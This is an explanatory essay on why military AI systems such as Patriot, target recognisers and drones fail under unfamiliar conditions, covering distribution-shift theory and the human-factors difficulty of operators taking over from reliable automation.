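# Military AI outside its training conditions, and the difficulty of human takeover

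## The two problems and how they are connected

Automated military systems detect and identify objects, recommend action against them and in some cases attack them without waiting for a person. Engineers build and test these systems on assumptions about sensors, targets, terrain and opponents. When those assumptions stop holding, a system that did well in trials can make serious errors with no sign that anything is wrong. Specialists in machine learning study this problem. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied a second problem for decades. A person who supervises a reliable machine gradually stops following what it does, and then struggles to step in when it goes wrong. The two problems are connected because armed forces usually guard against a machine's errors by putting a person in charge of it, and that person may no longer be following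 it closely enough to step in.

### Four kinds of system

Militaries have long used automation in air defence. The US Army has used Patriot, a system of radars and missile launchers, since 1984. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its radar detects an object and its computer classifies it. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes two modes for what happens next. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews need automatic mode against ballistic missiles because the steps of such an engagement are too complex and quick for people to take part in each one.

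Automatic target recognition is software that searches the output of a camera, radar or infrared sensor for objects and labels them, for example as tanks, lorries or launchers. The software determines which objects appear on the operator's screen and how they are labelled, and the operator decides whether to attack. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, classes a weapon with such functions as semi-autonomous as long as an operator still decides which targets to engage. This control is incomplete, because the operator can reject a wrong label but can hardly correct the software when it fails to mark a vehicle.

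Drones differ widely in how much they leave to the operator, as the examples in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* show. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target that an operator had selected even after the data link failed. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The Russian V2U can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. Outsiders find such claims hard to check. Analysts and the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 still disagree about whether that drone acted autonomously in Libya.

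Decision support built on language models does not fire weapons. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Scale AI's Defense Llama as one such system, for command, targeting and the synthesis of reports. Based on public information up to 2024, the paper classes it as demonstrated, not deployed. The model selects and summarises information and may propose a course of action, and a commander or staff officer decides. Scale AI also promotes "agentic warfare", in which such systems would plan and carry out several steps themselves. Just Security notes that it is unclear where this would fall among the Pentagon's categories, which describe weapons, not advice.

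### Written rules and learned behaviour

Patriot's automatic mode, in the form Hawley describes, follows rules that engineers wrote. Such a system might compare a radar track's speed, height and course with fixed limits and classify the track accordingly. Engineers don't write these limits for a learned system. They give a model many examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match. The model's behaviour comes from the examples, and nobody can read a list of the conditions under which that behaviour will hold from those numbers.

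An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the examples on which engineers trained the system. The term is exact only for learned systems, because only they have training examples to compare the input with. For a rule-based system, the equivalent is a situation outside its designers' assumptions. For example, one of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered and ambiguous airspace, where Hawley judged mistakes of identity considerably more likely.

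The same thing can happen in a learned system. Suppose engineers train a model to recognize vehicles using pictures from a desert, test it on other pictures from that desert, and find that it labels 99% of them correctly. The army then uses it in a snowy region, where snow covers the hulls and hides the shadows and wheel tracks that the model had learned to rely on, though the engineers never intended this. The model still gives every object one of its labels because its designers gave it no other option. Specialists use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the conditions in which a model is used and those in which it was trained and tested.

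The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions within which a system has been shown to work. It can be narrower than the training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that engineers train on many kinds of landscape but validate only in temperate Europe. It may do worse in the tropics, where nobody tested it, and repeatedly tuning it to the European tests can reduce its performance there further. The US Department of Defense applies a version of this idea by requiring AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. It also requires a new senior review if the intended environment of an approved autonomous weapon changes substantially.

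The limits of the performance envelope are much harder to establish for learned systems. Testers cannot try every condition, so they try some and infer the rest. The Department of Defense's office for developmental testing considers comprehensive testing of a complex system feasible only when testers can describe its performance envelope, which lets them interpolate between the points they tested. Learned systems often react chaotically to small changes in the input. When they do, good results at two neighbouring points guarantee little about performance between them.

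Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance, often without warning, once a system leaves its operating envelope. Hawley uses the word for Patriot's written rules, which could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use it for learned models, and add that a change a person would think irrelevant may set off the drop. Nothing has to be broken in either case. The Pentagon's definition of failure accordingly includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" alongside malfunctions, coding errors and enemy decoys.

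### The person's place in the loop

In supervisory control, the machine acts while a person sets goals, monitors and may intervene. Hawley points out that the supervisor receives information about the system through an intermediary, typically a computer. If the machine has misclassified an aircraft, the display may therefore show the wrong classification as fact.

People in the field describe the supervisor's position in relation to a "loop" of decision and action. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) sets out three positions, which correspond only roughly to the Pentagon's categories.

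| Position | If the person does nothing | Example | Nearest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop: must approve each action | The machine waits | Patriot in semi-automatic mode | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop: may stop an action | The machine goes ahead | Patriot in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop: cannot intervene in time | The machine goes ahead | A drone that selects its own target after losing its radio link | Autonomous |

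The match is only approximate because the Pentagon also counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous. An operator picks the target, but the missile's seeker may not lock on until after launch, and it needs no further approval to do so.

*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS, June 2026) quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the directive's 2023 update at the Pentagon, treats that requirement as a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The directive's text supports Horowitz. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and defines a class of weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. The text may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update,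 according to a letter from Senator Gallego (2026) to the Defense Secretary. Gallego feared that a rapid update might compress testing or curtail operators' judgement.

A person may also have permission to intervene but not the ability. Scharre observes that correcting a failure takes time, because signals must travel and the person must recognize that the system is misbehaving and then choose a remedy. The time budget runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment at which intervention still works. A person who needs longer than that is in practice out of the loop, even if formally on the loop.

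How long the person needs depends heavily on situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An air-defence operator might see a track on the screen, understand that it is a friendly aircraft returning home, and anticipate that it will soon cross the area the battery defends. A cognitively detached operator sits at the controls but has not been following the machine's decisions. Human-factors writers often also call this person "out of the loop", which can be confusing because a detached operator may have every means of intervening and lack only the understanding.

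### Noticing, overruling and taking over

Discussions of human control often run together three tasks that make different demands on people.

To notice a failure, a person must stay attentive through long periods when nothing happens, and must often detect the problem without an alarm. An Army general described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

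To overrule a recommendation, a person rejects a specific output that the machine has presented, and the machine may wait for the decision. Inattention is less of a problem here than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. For example, an intelligence analyst who approves a wrongly labelled building may have had hours to look at it.

Takeover happens when a person goes from monitoring a system back to making the decision or controlling the system. The person needs situation awareness, practised skill and enough time. Takeover involves more than pressing a stop button, because the task may still need to be done. A drone that breaks off an attack may do no harm, but an air-defence battery that stops firing during a missile raid leaves the people it protects exposed, so someone has to continue the defence by other means.

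Detecting a fault in a system and taking over from it are separate tasks, and success at one does not imply success at the other. An operator can notice at once that a classification looks odd and still have no idea what the aircraft is. An officer with information from outside the system can overrule a recommendation without having detected any fault in the software. Evidence about one task is limited in the same way, since an experiment in which people accept bad advice without time pressure does not measure how many seconds a crew needs to regain control of an engagement.

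### Why the two problems may make each other worse

The usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that the person provides a second safeguard. Scharre calls the human in the loop a "natural fail-safe", who can halt a failing weapon before it does more damage. The National Academies make a similar argument about AI in general. In the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Human-AI Teaming*, they call AI brittle and inadequate to operate alone in many novel situations, and conclude that people must manage it carefully.

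A second barrier is most useful when it fails independently of the first, and there is reason to doubt that human takeover does. Because the machine handles ordinary cases well, the person practises less and checks less. When the machine then fails on a case outside its operating envelope, which is hard because it is unfamiliar, the case passes to a person who is less prepared to handle it because of the machine's earlier success.

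The share of all labels that are wrong and get past the operator equals the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the operator misses. In the case of the invented desert model, using made-up figures, the model is wrong 1 time in 100 in the desert and an alert operator misses 1 error in 10, so 1 label in 1,000 is an error that gets through. In the snow, the model is wrong 20 times in 100. Planners who account for this higher error rate but assume an equally alert operator would expect 2 labels in 100 to be errors that get through. But if months of correct labels have made the operator less alert, and they now miss 7 errors in 10, the figure is 14 in 100, seven times what the planners expected.

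Hawley, who worked with Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years, supports much of this chain. He cites considerable evidence that when a machine takes over operators' tasks, they detect abnormal situations later and take longer to resume control. Endsley gave a similar warning about AI in comments to the US standards institute NIST, and attributed the effect to low vigilance and lack of active engagement. Hawley also reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's upgraded software, particularly when events did not go as planned and crews faced situations they had never seen. His report connects the two problems in a single setting, but it is an insider's account and gives no counts.

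The link between the two problems could fail at several points. A person may easily spot and overrule a model's error on an unfamiliar input, since telling a snowdrift from a tank takes no special training. A timely warning could give the operator enough time to regain an understanding of events. Scharre and Hawley may also both be right, because Scharre's fail-safe relies on a person who approves every engagement, while Hawley is pessimistic about people who only monitor. Manual control is not always safer, since Hawley accepts that a large missile salvo could overwhelm a crew working by hand. The connection therefore needs to be tested, and it depends on whether operators do worse on the unfamiliar cases that defeat the machine than on its errors in general.

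### The evidence, and what secrecy removes from it

Tests of recognition models measure how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs, but the images researchers can use openly seldom come from fielded weapons. Experiments on people can isolate a cause, such as how long a volunteer has been monitoring, but volunteers in a simulator do not fear for their lives. Accident investigations deal with real crews under real pressure, but because they start from disasters, they cannot show how often crews succeeded. Reports from wars are the most current and the hardest to verify, since much of the information comes from manufacturers and the warring sides. Trials of remedies show whether a warning or a training course helps in the conditions of the trial.

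Armed forces hold the data that would settle the most questions, such as how often a given weapon errs, in which conditions, and how often its crew catches the error. They have reason to classify this data, because an enemy who knew the conditions in which a weapon fails could use them to defeat it. Test procedures are more public than test results. The Department of Defense has published *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers the difficulties that arise when designers remove operators or greatly reduce their role. When the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, finished evaluating the F-35 fighter in 2024, its director described sharing the results with department leaders and members of the congressional defence committees. Public studies can therefore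 show that a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect, but rarely how often it occurs in a specific weapon.

Official audits disclose a little about military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) called an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, "a rare look" at such projects. The review covered 10 out of more than 300. Officials on six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the missing data may not exist even in classified records. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the independent test office's oversight list in February 2026 included only 15 of the roughly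 110 active programmes on one fast-track route.

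## Theory: why trained systems fail under new conditions

Engineers train a model to minimize its average error on a set of labelled examples, then test it on examples held back from the same collection. The test predicts performance in the field if the training examples, test examples and field inputs all come from the same distribution, meaning the frequencies with which each kind of input occurs with each correct label. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares such a test to a contract that covers the model's overall performance on future data from the training distribution, but not from any other.

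It also covers only average accuracy. If missile launchers make up 1 in 1,000 of the test images, a model that mislabels every launcher loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, expresses a model's error in use as its error on the training distribution plus the additional error caused by the change in distribution. More examples from the training distribution help engineers estimate and reduce the error there, but they reveal little about the additional error. The additional error can be large because the new inputs lie in a region the training data never covered, the correct labels now follow a different rule, or the model relied on a cue that worked only in the training data.

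### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for the input, such as an image, and Y for its correct label. P(X) is the frequency of each input and P(Y) the frequency of each label. P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs that objects with a given label produce.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. This happens, for example, when an army trains a recogniser on daytime images and then uses it at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a tank is the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists less obvious causes, including a worn sensor mount that makes the camera vibrate and a software module that expects Celsius when the system supplies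 Fahrenheit.

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a recogniser trained on images full of tanks might be used on a road where nearly every vehicle is civilian, though each kind of vehicle looks the same as it did in training. Hodge and colleagues also count it as label shift when a class that was absent from training appears, such as a new type of drone.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. Suppose only friendly forces drive a certain lorry until the enemy captures several dozen. A picture of that lorry, which used to mean "friendly", may now mean "hostile". A model trained before the capture cannot learn this from the picture. The opposite change, when friendly troops start using captured enemy vehicles, could lead to fratricide.

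Real deployments often mix these shifts. A move from desert to snow can change what vehicles look like, how many of them are military and which side uses them. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable has not changed. For example, engineers can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to training images that resemble the new conditions, but this works only if the labelling rule has stayed the same. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) points out that no statistical test can verify that assumption when the new images have no labels.

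### A change of base rates

Label shift can ruin a system's usefulness even when the model performs exactly as well as it did in testing. Take an invented recogniser with a hit rate of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of real targets, and a false-alarm rate of 2%, meaning that it also flags 2% of other objects. Its precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of all objects that are targets, then

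precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

The table shows the formula's results for 100,000 objects at a test range where 30% are targets, and for 100,000 objects in a region where 0.5% are targets.

| | Test range | Region of use |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 30,000 | 500 |
| Targets flagged | 28,500 | 475 |
| Other objects flagged | 1,400 | 1,990 |
| Precision | 95.3% | 19.3% |
| All objects labelled correctly | 97.1% | 98.0% |

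About 19 flags in 20 are correct at the test range, but about 4 in 5 are wrong in the region of use. Overall accuracy has still risen slightly, because most objects are now non-targets that are easy to classify correctly. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the system had improved. To restore the original precision at the same hit rate, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.023%, a factor of roughly 85. The calculation is also optimistic, because it holds both rates fixed when a new region would probably change them too.

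### A limit on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained in one setting, the source, should do well in another, the target. Their answer for a model h that chooses between two labels, leaving out a correction for limited samples, is

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ.

Here εₜ(h) is the model's error in the target conditions and εₛ(h) its error in the source conditions, which ordinary testing estimates.

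The divergence d measures how much the source and target inputs differ for a given family of models. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs of models. Estimating it requires no labels, so an army could in principle use unlabelled reconnaissance images.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model can achieve. It is small when one rule works in both places, but it may be large in the captured-lorry case. If the correct label flips for 40% of otherwise unchanged images, every model gets each of those images wrong either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.4.

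The proof compares h with this best joint model. The target error of h can't exceed the joint model's target error plus the rate at which the two models disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most half the divergence, and their disagreement rate on source inputs can't exceed the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

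Suppose the source error is 0.01, half the divergence is 0.45 and λ is 0.05. The bound is then 0.51, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing at random between two labels, which would be wrong half the time. The model might still be wrong only 2% of the time, because the bound gives only the maximum error.

The bound rarely gives a useful number, even when its terms look more favourable. Calculating λ requires labelled data from the target conditions, and an army with enough of it could measure the model's error directly. Calculating the divergence requires searching every pair of models in the family, which Breitholtz and Johansson call intractable for neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition. An incomplete search would underestimate the divergence. In a flexible family, some pair of models will also disagree on almost any input, and a survey, *Transferability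 in Deep Learning* (2022), notes that the divergence becomes meaningless when the family is too large.

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds of this general kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated the value of a whole bound. They then tested four bounds on digit images and X-rays under favourable assumptions. All four gave a ceiling above 100% error, which rules nothing out. Some became informative once the researchers used part of the training data to choose the starting point for the calculation, but this relied on assuming that the labelling rule stayed the same and that the training data covered every kind of input in the new conditions.

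War often breaks the second assumption. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that older definitions of concept shift break down when some new inputs lie wholly outside the training data, because the old labelling rule is undefined for those inputs. Their alternative measure pairs each new input mainly with nearby old ones and compares the labels, and researchers can estimate it from samples. But the estimate uses labels from both settings, so it is better suited to analysing a shift after labelled data arrive than to predicting one.

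Without labelled examples from the new conditions, no training method can guarantee accurate answers there. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this with two imaginary worlds that match on every training example but have opposite labels in a region the training data never reached. Any method that sees only the training data must produce the same model for both worlds. With only two possible labels, each answer the model gives in that region is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one world it is wrong on at least half of the region's inputs. Correctly labelling an unfamiliar vehicle therefore depends on some assumption linking it to familiar ones, such as that hostile launchers resemble each other.

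### Incidental cues

A model can also fail on objects that the training data did cover if it relied on incidental cues, like the shadows and wheel tracks in the desert example. D'Amour and colleagues describe a diagnostic model that came to rely heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous. The marks were informative in the training images, but a model meant to help with diagnosis would receive images before any doctor had marked them.

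A military image collection could contain similar cues. Suppose most pictures of enemy launchers come from drones overhead and most pictures of friendly launchers come from cameras on the ground. If the viewing angle predicts the label for 95% of the training images, a model that uses only the angle scores 95% on similar test images. Its score falls to 20% in the field if the angle matches the label for only 20% of images there. These figures are invented, but the reasoning follows a simple model in *From Approximation to Emergence*, in which a stable feature determines the label in every environment and an incidental feature correlates with it to a different degree in each.

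To find an incidental cue, engineers need environments in which the cue varies while the object stays the same, for example friendly and enemy launchers filmed from both angles. Collecting more images with the same pattern won't reveal it. Training methods that select stable features also depend on this variation, because an incidental cue that never varies looks as stable as a real one.

### Models that are equal in testing and different in use

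Even training data without a strong misleading cue may allow several solutions. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well in ordinary tests. Small arbitrary choices then determine which one the engineers get.

Researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. Accuracy also dropped sharply, but the wider spread is the evidence for underspecification, because a fault in the shared training data alone would tend to harm all 50 networks in the same way. A typical pair of networks disagreed on the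 labels for about 25% of ordinary photographs and for 51% of photographs showing the same classes of object in unusual settings.

D'Amour and colleagues' similar experiment with eye scans is closer to a change of military sensor. It used ten models that differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training. For two of them, confidence scores matched accuracy almost equally well on every camera type used in training, but the two models behaved quite differently on a type absent from training.

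If military recognisers behave in the same way, a field trial of one version is weak evidence of how its replacement will behave. Engineers could retrain the model on the same data, obtain the same test score and unknowingly change how it behaves in snow. Choosing the version with the best test score wouldn't solve this. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that performance under training conditions can't guide the choice of a model for new conditions without further assumptions.

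### Confidence far from the training data

A model can report high confidence on an unfamiliar object. Classifiers usually produce a score for each label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. These percentages compare the known labels with each other but don't measure whether the object belongs to any of them, so an unfamiliar object can receive 99% for "tank" just because "lorry" and "launcher" score much lower.

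*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for a common class of neural networks. These networks use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for each label changes linearly with the input. An input moved far enough in almost any direction enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. As it moves further, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of about 88%, a gap of 4 about 98% and a gap of 10 more than 99.99%. Under a mild technical condition, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away, whether or not the label makes sense.

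Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary images, because pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. Overconfidence also isn't inevitable. They prove that another type of network, which scores inputs by their closeness to stored points, spreads its confidence almost evenly across the labels when an input is far from the training data. They also report that extra training on noise images reduced overconfidence on several unrelated sets of images.

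More elaborate guarantees have a similar weakness. In conformal prediction, a model gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and engineers use a sample of labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the correct label, for example, 90% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that the guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as that sample. An army that calibrated the sets in one region would lose the guarantee in another. Software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly is a separate remedy and needs its own tests.

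### Why war makes the problem worse

Civilian systems face all these difficulties too, but in war they occur together. The events that matter most are rare, and Hodge and colleagues note that some data for safety-critical systems are too expensive or dangerous to collect. An army can photograph its own vehicles for weeks in peacetime, but it may have only a few images of an enemy's newest launcher, and none of it in combat.

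Labels are also hard to obtain. Engineers can use an image from the front for training or testing only after someone establishes what it shows, which may be impossible if the object lies behind enemy lines or has burned. Crews also alter their vehicles and both sides introduce new equipment, so some labels may be out of date by the time engineers have gathered enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that uncertainty about what AI weapons can do gives states a reason to seek out real combat in which to test them.

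Military use differs from civilian use mainly because an opponent can study a recogniser's mistakes and create the conditions that cause them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is wrong 2% of the time in clear conditions, 5% in haze and 40% in one unusual setting, and that these occur 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. Its average error is 2.65%, but an opponent who can create the unusual setting at will can push the error towards 40%. An average over naturally occurring conditions can therefore be the wrong measure in war. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a better measure for this purpose, the worst error across a stated set of possible environments.

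An opponent can choose to deceive a trained system by changing what its sensor receives or by moving the fighting to conditions that the model handles badly. The opponent doesn't need to know how the model works and only has to notice which measures succeed and repeat them. But these measures take time and money, some of them hinder the side that uses them, and an opponent may never find out what the system failed to recognise.

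Engineers can train a model to improve its results on the group of examples where it does worst, instead of its average result, so that good results on common cases don't hide a bad result on a rare one. This helps only with groups that are in the training data. Planners also have to choose which environments to train for. No model can do well if they include every conceivable trick, but if they include only tricks they have already seen, they leave out any new ones the opponent devises.

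### Whether larger and more varied training removes the problem

There are good reasons to expect larger models and more training data to help. Snow is hardly a new condition for a model trained on millions of snowy scenes. Varied data also make incidental cues less reliable, since a launcher filmed from every angle can't be recognised by angle alone. Early training on very large datasets narrows the range of solutions that later training is likely to reach, which *Transferability in Deep Learning* considers necessary for some methods of adapting a model to new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues also cite several studies in which larger models and more data improved results on a wide range of stress tests.

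A 2020 experiment shows that better average results can leave underspecification in place. Researchers repeated the final stage of training a large network 30 times with different random choices, after early training on about 300 million images. The network was more accurate than a smaller one in ordinary tests and in every stress test they reported. But its accuracy under severe changes of contrast varied about 20 times as much between versions as its ordinary accuracy did. Today's models are far larger, so these results don't establish how large the spread is now.

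Recent theory gives reasons to doubt that scale alone will solve this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that foundation models, which learn from very broad data before engineers adapt them to particular tasks, sharpen the question of how systems handle new conditions rather than settle it, because they still have to work in conditions that differ from their training mixture. The book also cautions that scaling laws, the regular curves relating a model's average error to its size and data, can miss rare failures, deliberate attacks and distribution shift. A model's average error can fall smoothly while the model still fails disastrously on a rare case.

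Extra computation during use has a similar limit. A model that gives the right answer half the time will produce at least one right answer in five independent attempts about 97% of the time. But if all five attempts rely on the same misleading cue, they will probably share the same mistake. Even when one attempt is right, something has to identify it. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but there may be no comparable way to check the identification of a distant, partly hidden vehicle before the decision to attack.

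More data and better training help with some kinds of shift more than others. More varied images can turn many covariate shifts into familiar conditions, but they can't show that the enemy captured a fleet of lorries last week, although another source of information might. Better training can lower the false-alarm rate, but when targets are very rare, that rate has to be extremely low before most alarms are correct. An opponent can also look for whatever the larger collection of images still lacks.

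A more modest aim is to guarantee a model's accuracy only when the new inputs pass a check. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learning procedure receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new conditions, and must either return a model with low error or reject the new data. If it rejects the data, a military user would still need to settle who or what should make the decision instead.

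## Theory: why a monitoring person is slow to take over

When a learned system rejects or mislabels an unfamiliar input, armed forces usually expect a person to deal with the result. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this expectation often fails. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and drew on other people's studies rather than her own experiment. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco applied much of her argument to air defence.

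### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator then gets the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may have little to do with each other. In an air-defence battery, for example, the computer might track aircraft and schedule missiles, while the crew handles ambiguous tracks, monitors the computer, and takes over if it goes wrong.

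By the time an operator takes over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator will have to take unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that the operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Automation tends to produce the opposite, because an operator who only monitors gets little practice and so makes clumsy corrections, which create extra work.

An operator can't check a computer's decisions in real time, because engineers install the computer to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is a weak basis for choosing which ones to accept. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". A learned recogniser makes it harder, since it has no written rules for the operator to compare its labels with.

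She concludes that automation gives the operator a job that only someone actively controlling the process could do. This doesn't apply to processes that can stop safely and cheaply, for which she recommends automatic shutdown, or to those that change slowly, where the operator may have several minutes to work out what is happening. An air-defence crew during a missile raid has neither a safe, cheap way to stop nor several minutes to spare.

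Bainbridge also reports evidence in favour of automation. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned more when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think. Her argument is therefore strongest for people whose only job is to watch, and weaker for people who hand one task to automation so they can concentrate on another.

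### Endsley's claim about reliability

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) adds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. The National Academies list it beside a similar finding from a 2014 review, the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves the combined performance of person and machine when the automation works but can worsen it when the automation fails.

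Even if a crew is less likely to take over successfully when a more reliable machine fails, that machine can still cause fewer accidents overall. In an invented example, machine A makes 100 errors in 10,000 engagements and its crew corrects 90% of them, leaving 10. Machine B makes only 10 errors in the same number of engagements, but its crew has grown used to good results and corrects 40%, leaving 6.

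The machine that leaves fewer uncorrected errors inside the operating envelope can leave more outside it. If both machines make 500 errors in 10,000 engagements in unfamiliar terrain, and the crews still correct 90% of machine A's errors and 40% of machine B's, 50 errors remain with A and 300 with B. Endsley's claim matters most when a machine becomes less reliable in new conditions and its crew keeps its old habits.

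The National Academies cite critics who consider scales of "more" or "less" automation unscientific and say the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable. Endsley and the engineer David Kaber reply that the scales specify who does which part of a task, and so let researchers measure how each arrangement affects the person. The National Academies conclude that people working at intermediate levels of automation understand the situation better than people overseeing full automation, but that the improvement is generally too small to solve the problem.

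### Vigilance and attention

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a signal that rarely comes. Bainbridge cites studies, including Mackworth's of 1950, showing that even highly motivated people can watch effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published while Endsley was the service's chief scientist, warns that vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. The decline is established in psychology, but half an hour is a rough guide, and a commander can't use it to predict when a particular crew will miss a signal.

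Designers sometimes try to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log. This often fails because, as Bainbridge observes, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to monitor the system instead, which leaves the question of who will notice if the alarm stops working. A learned system can also mislabel an unfamiliar vehicle when no component has broken, and an alarm that detects only broken components will not sound.

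According to the National Academies, people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze. A wrong label on one of forty tracks could easily be all of these, especially if it looks the same on the screen as a correct label.

Inattention can also be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to check one of the machine's classifications, and the machine is wrong once in 10,000. The operator would find an average of one error per 28 hours of checking. The operator also has radio calls to answer and other crews to warn. Checking less to do more of this other work is a sensible use of time, even though an investigator might later call it complacency.

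If conditions change and the machine's error rate rises to 1 in 50, the same checking would find an error about every eight minutes. But the operator formed their habits under the old rate and may have seen no sign of the new one. The calculation also leaves out how much harm an error does. Preventing a single case of fratricide might well justify 28 hours of checking, so a commander could reasonably require more checks than an operator would choose to make.

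These figures are invented, and the account of attention as a sensible trade-off is a model. It is based on evidence that people pay less attention to automation when they have competing tasks, which the National Academies call the multitasking effect. It is harder to establish whether they weigh the costs and benefits, even unconsciously, or simply lose interest. The remedy depends on which is true, since a busy operator might be relieved of other duties, while a bored one might be told to concentrate.

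### An incomplete or outdated picture

An operator who looks at the screen at the right moment may still not understand what it shows. Bainbridge explains that people who control a process remember the predictions and decisions they have already made, including what they intend to do next, rather than raw readings. This mental picture takes time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

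In air defence, an engaged operator might remember that a track is a damaged aircraft whose pilot radioed ten minutes ago, and expect it to descend early. A detached operator sees the same symbol but, without that history, cannot tell what it means or what the aircraft will probably do.

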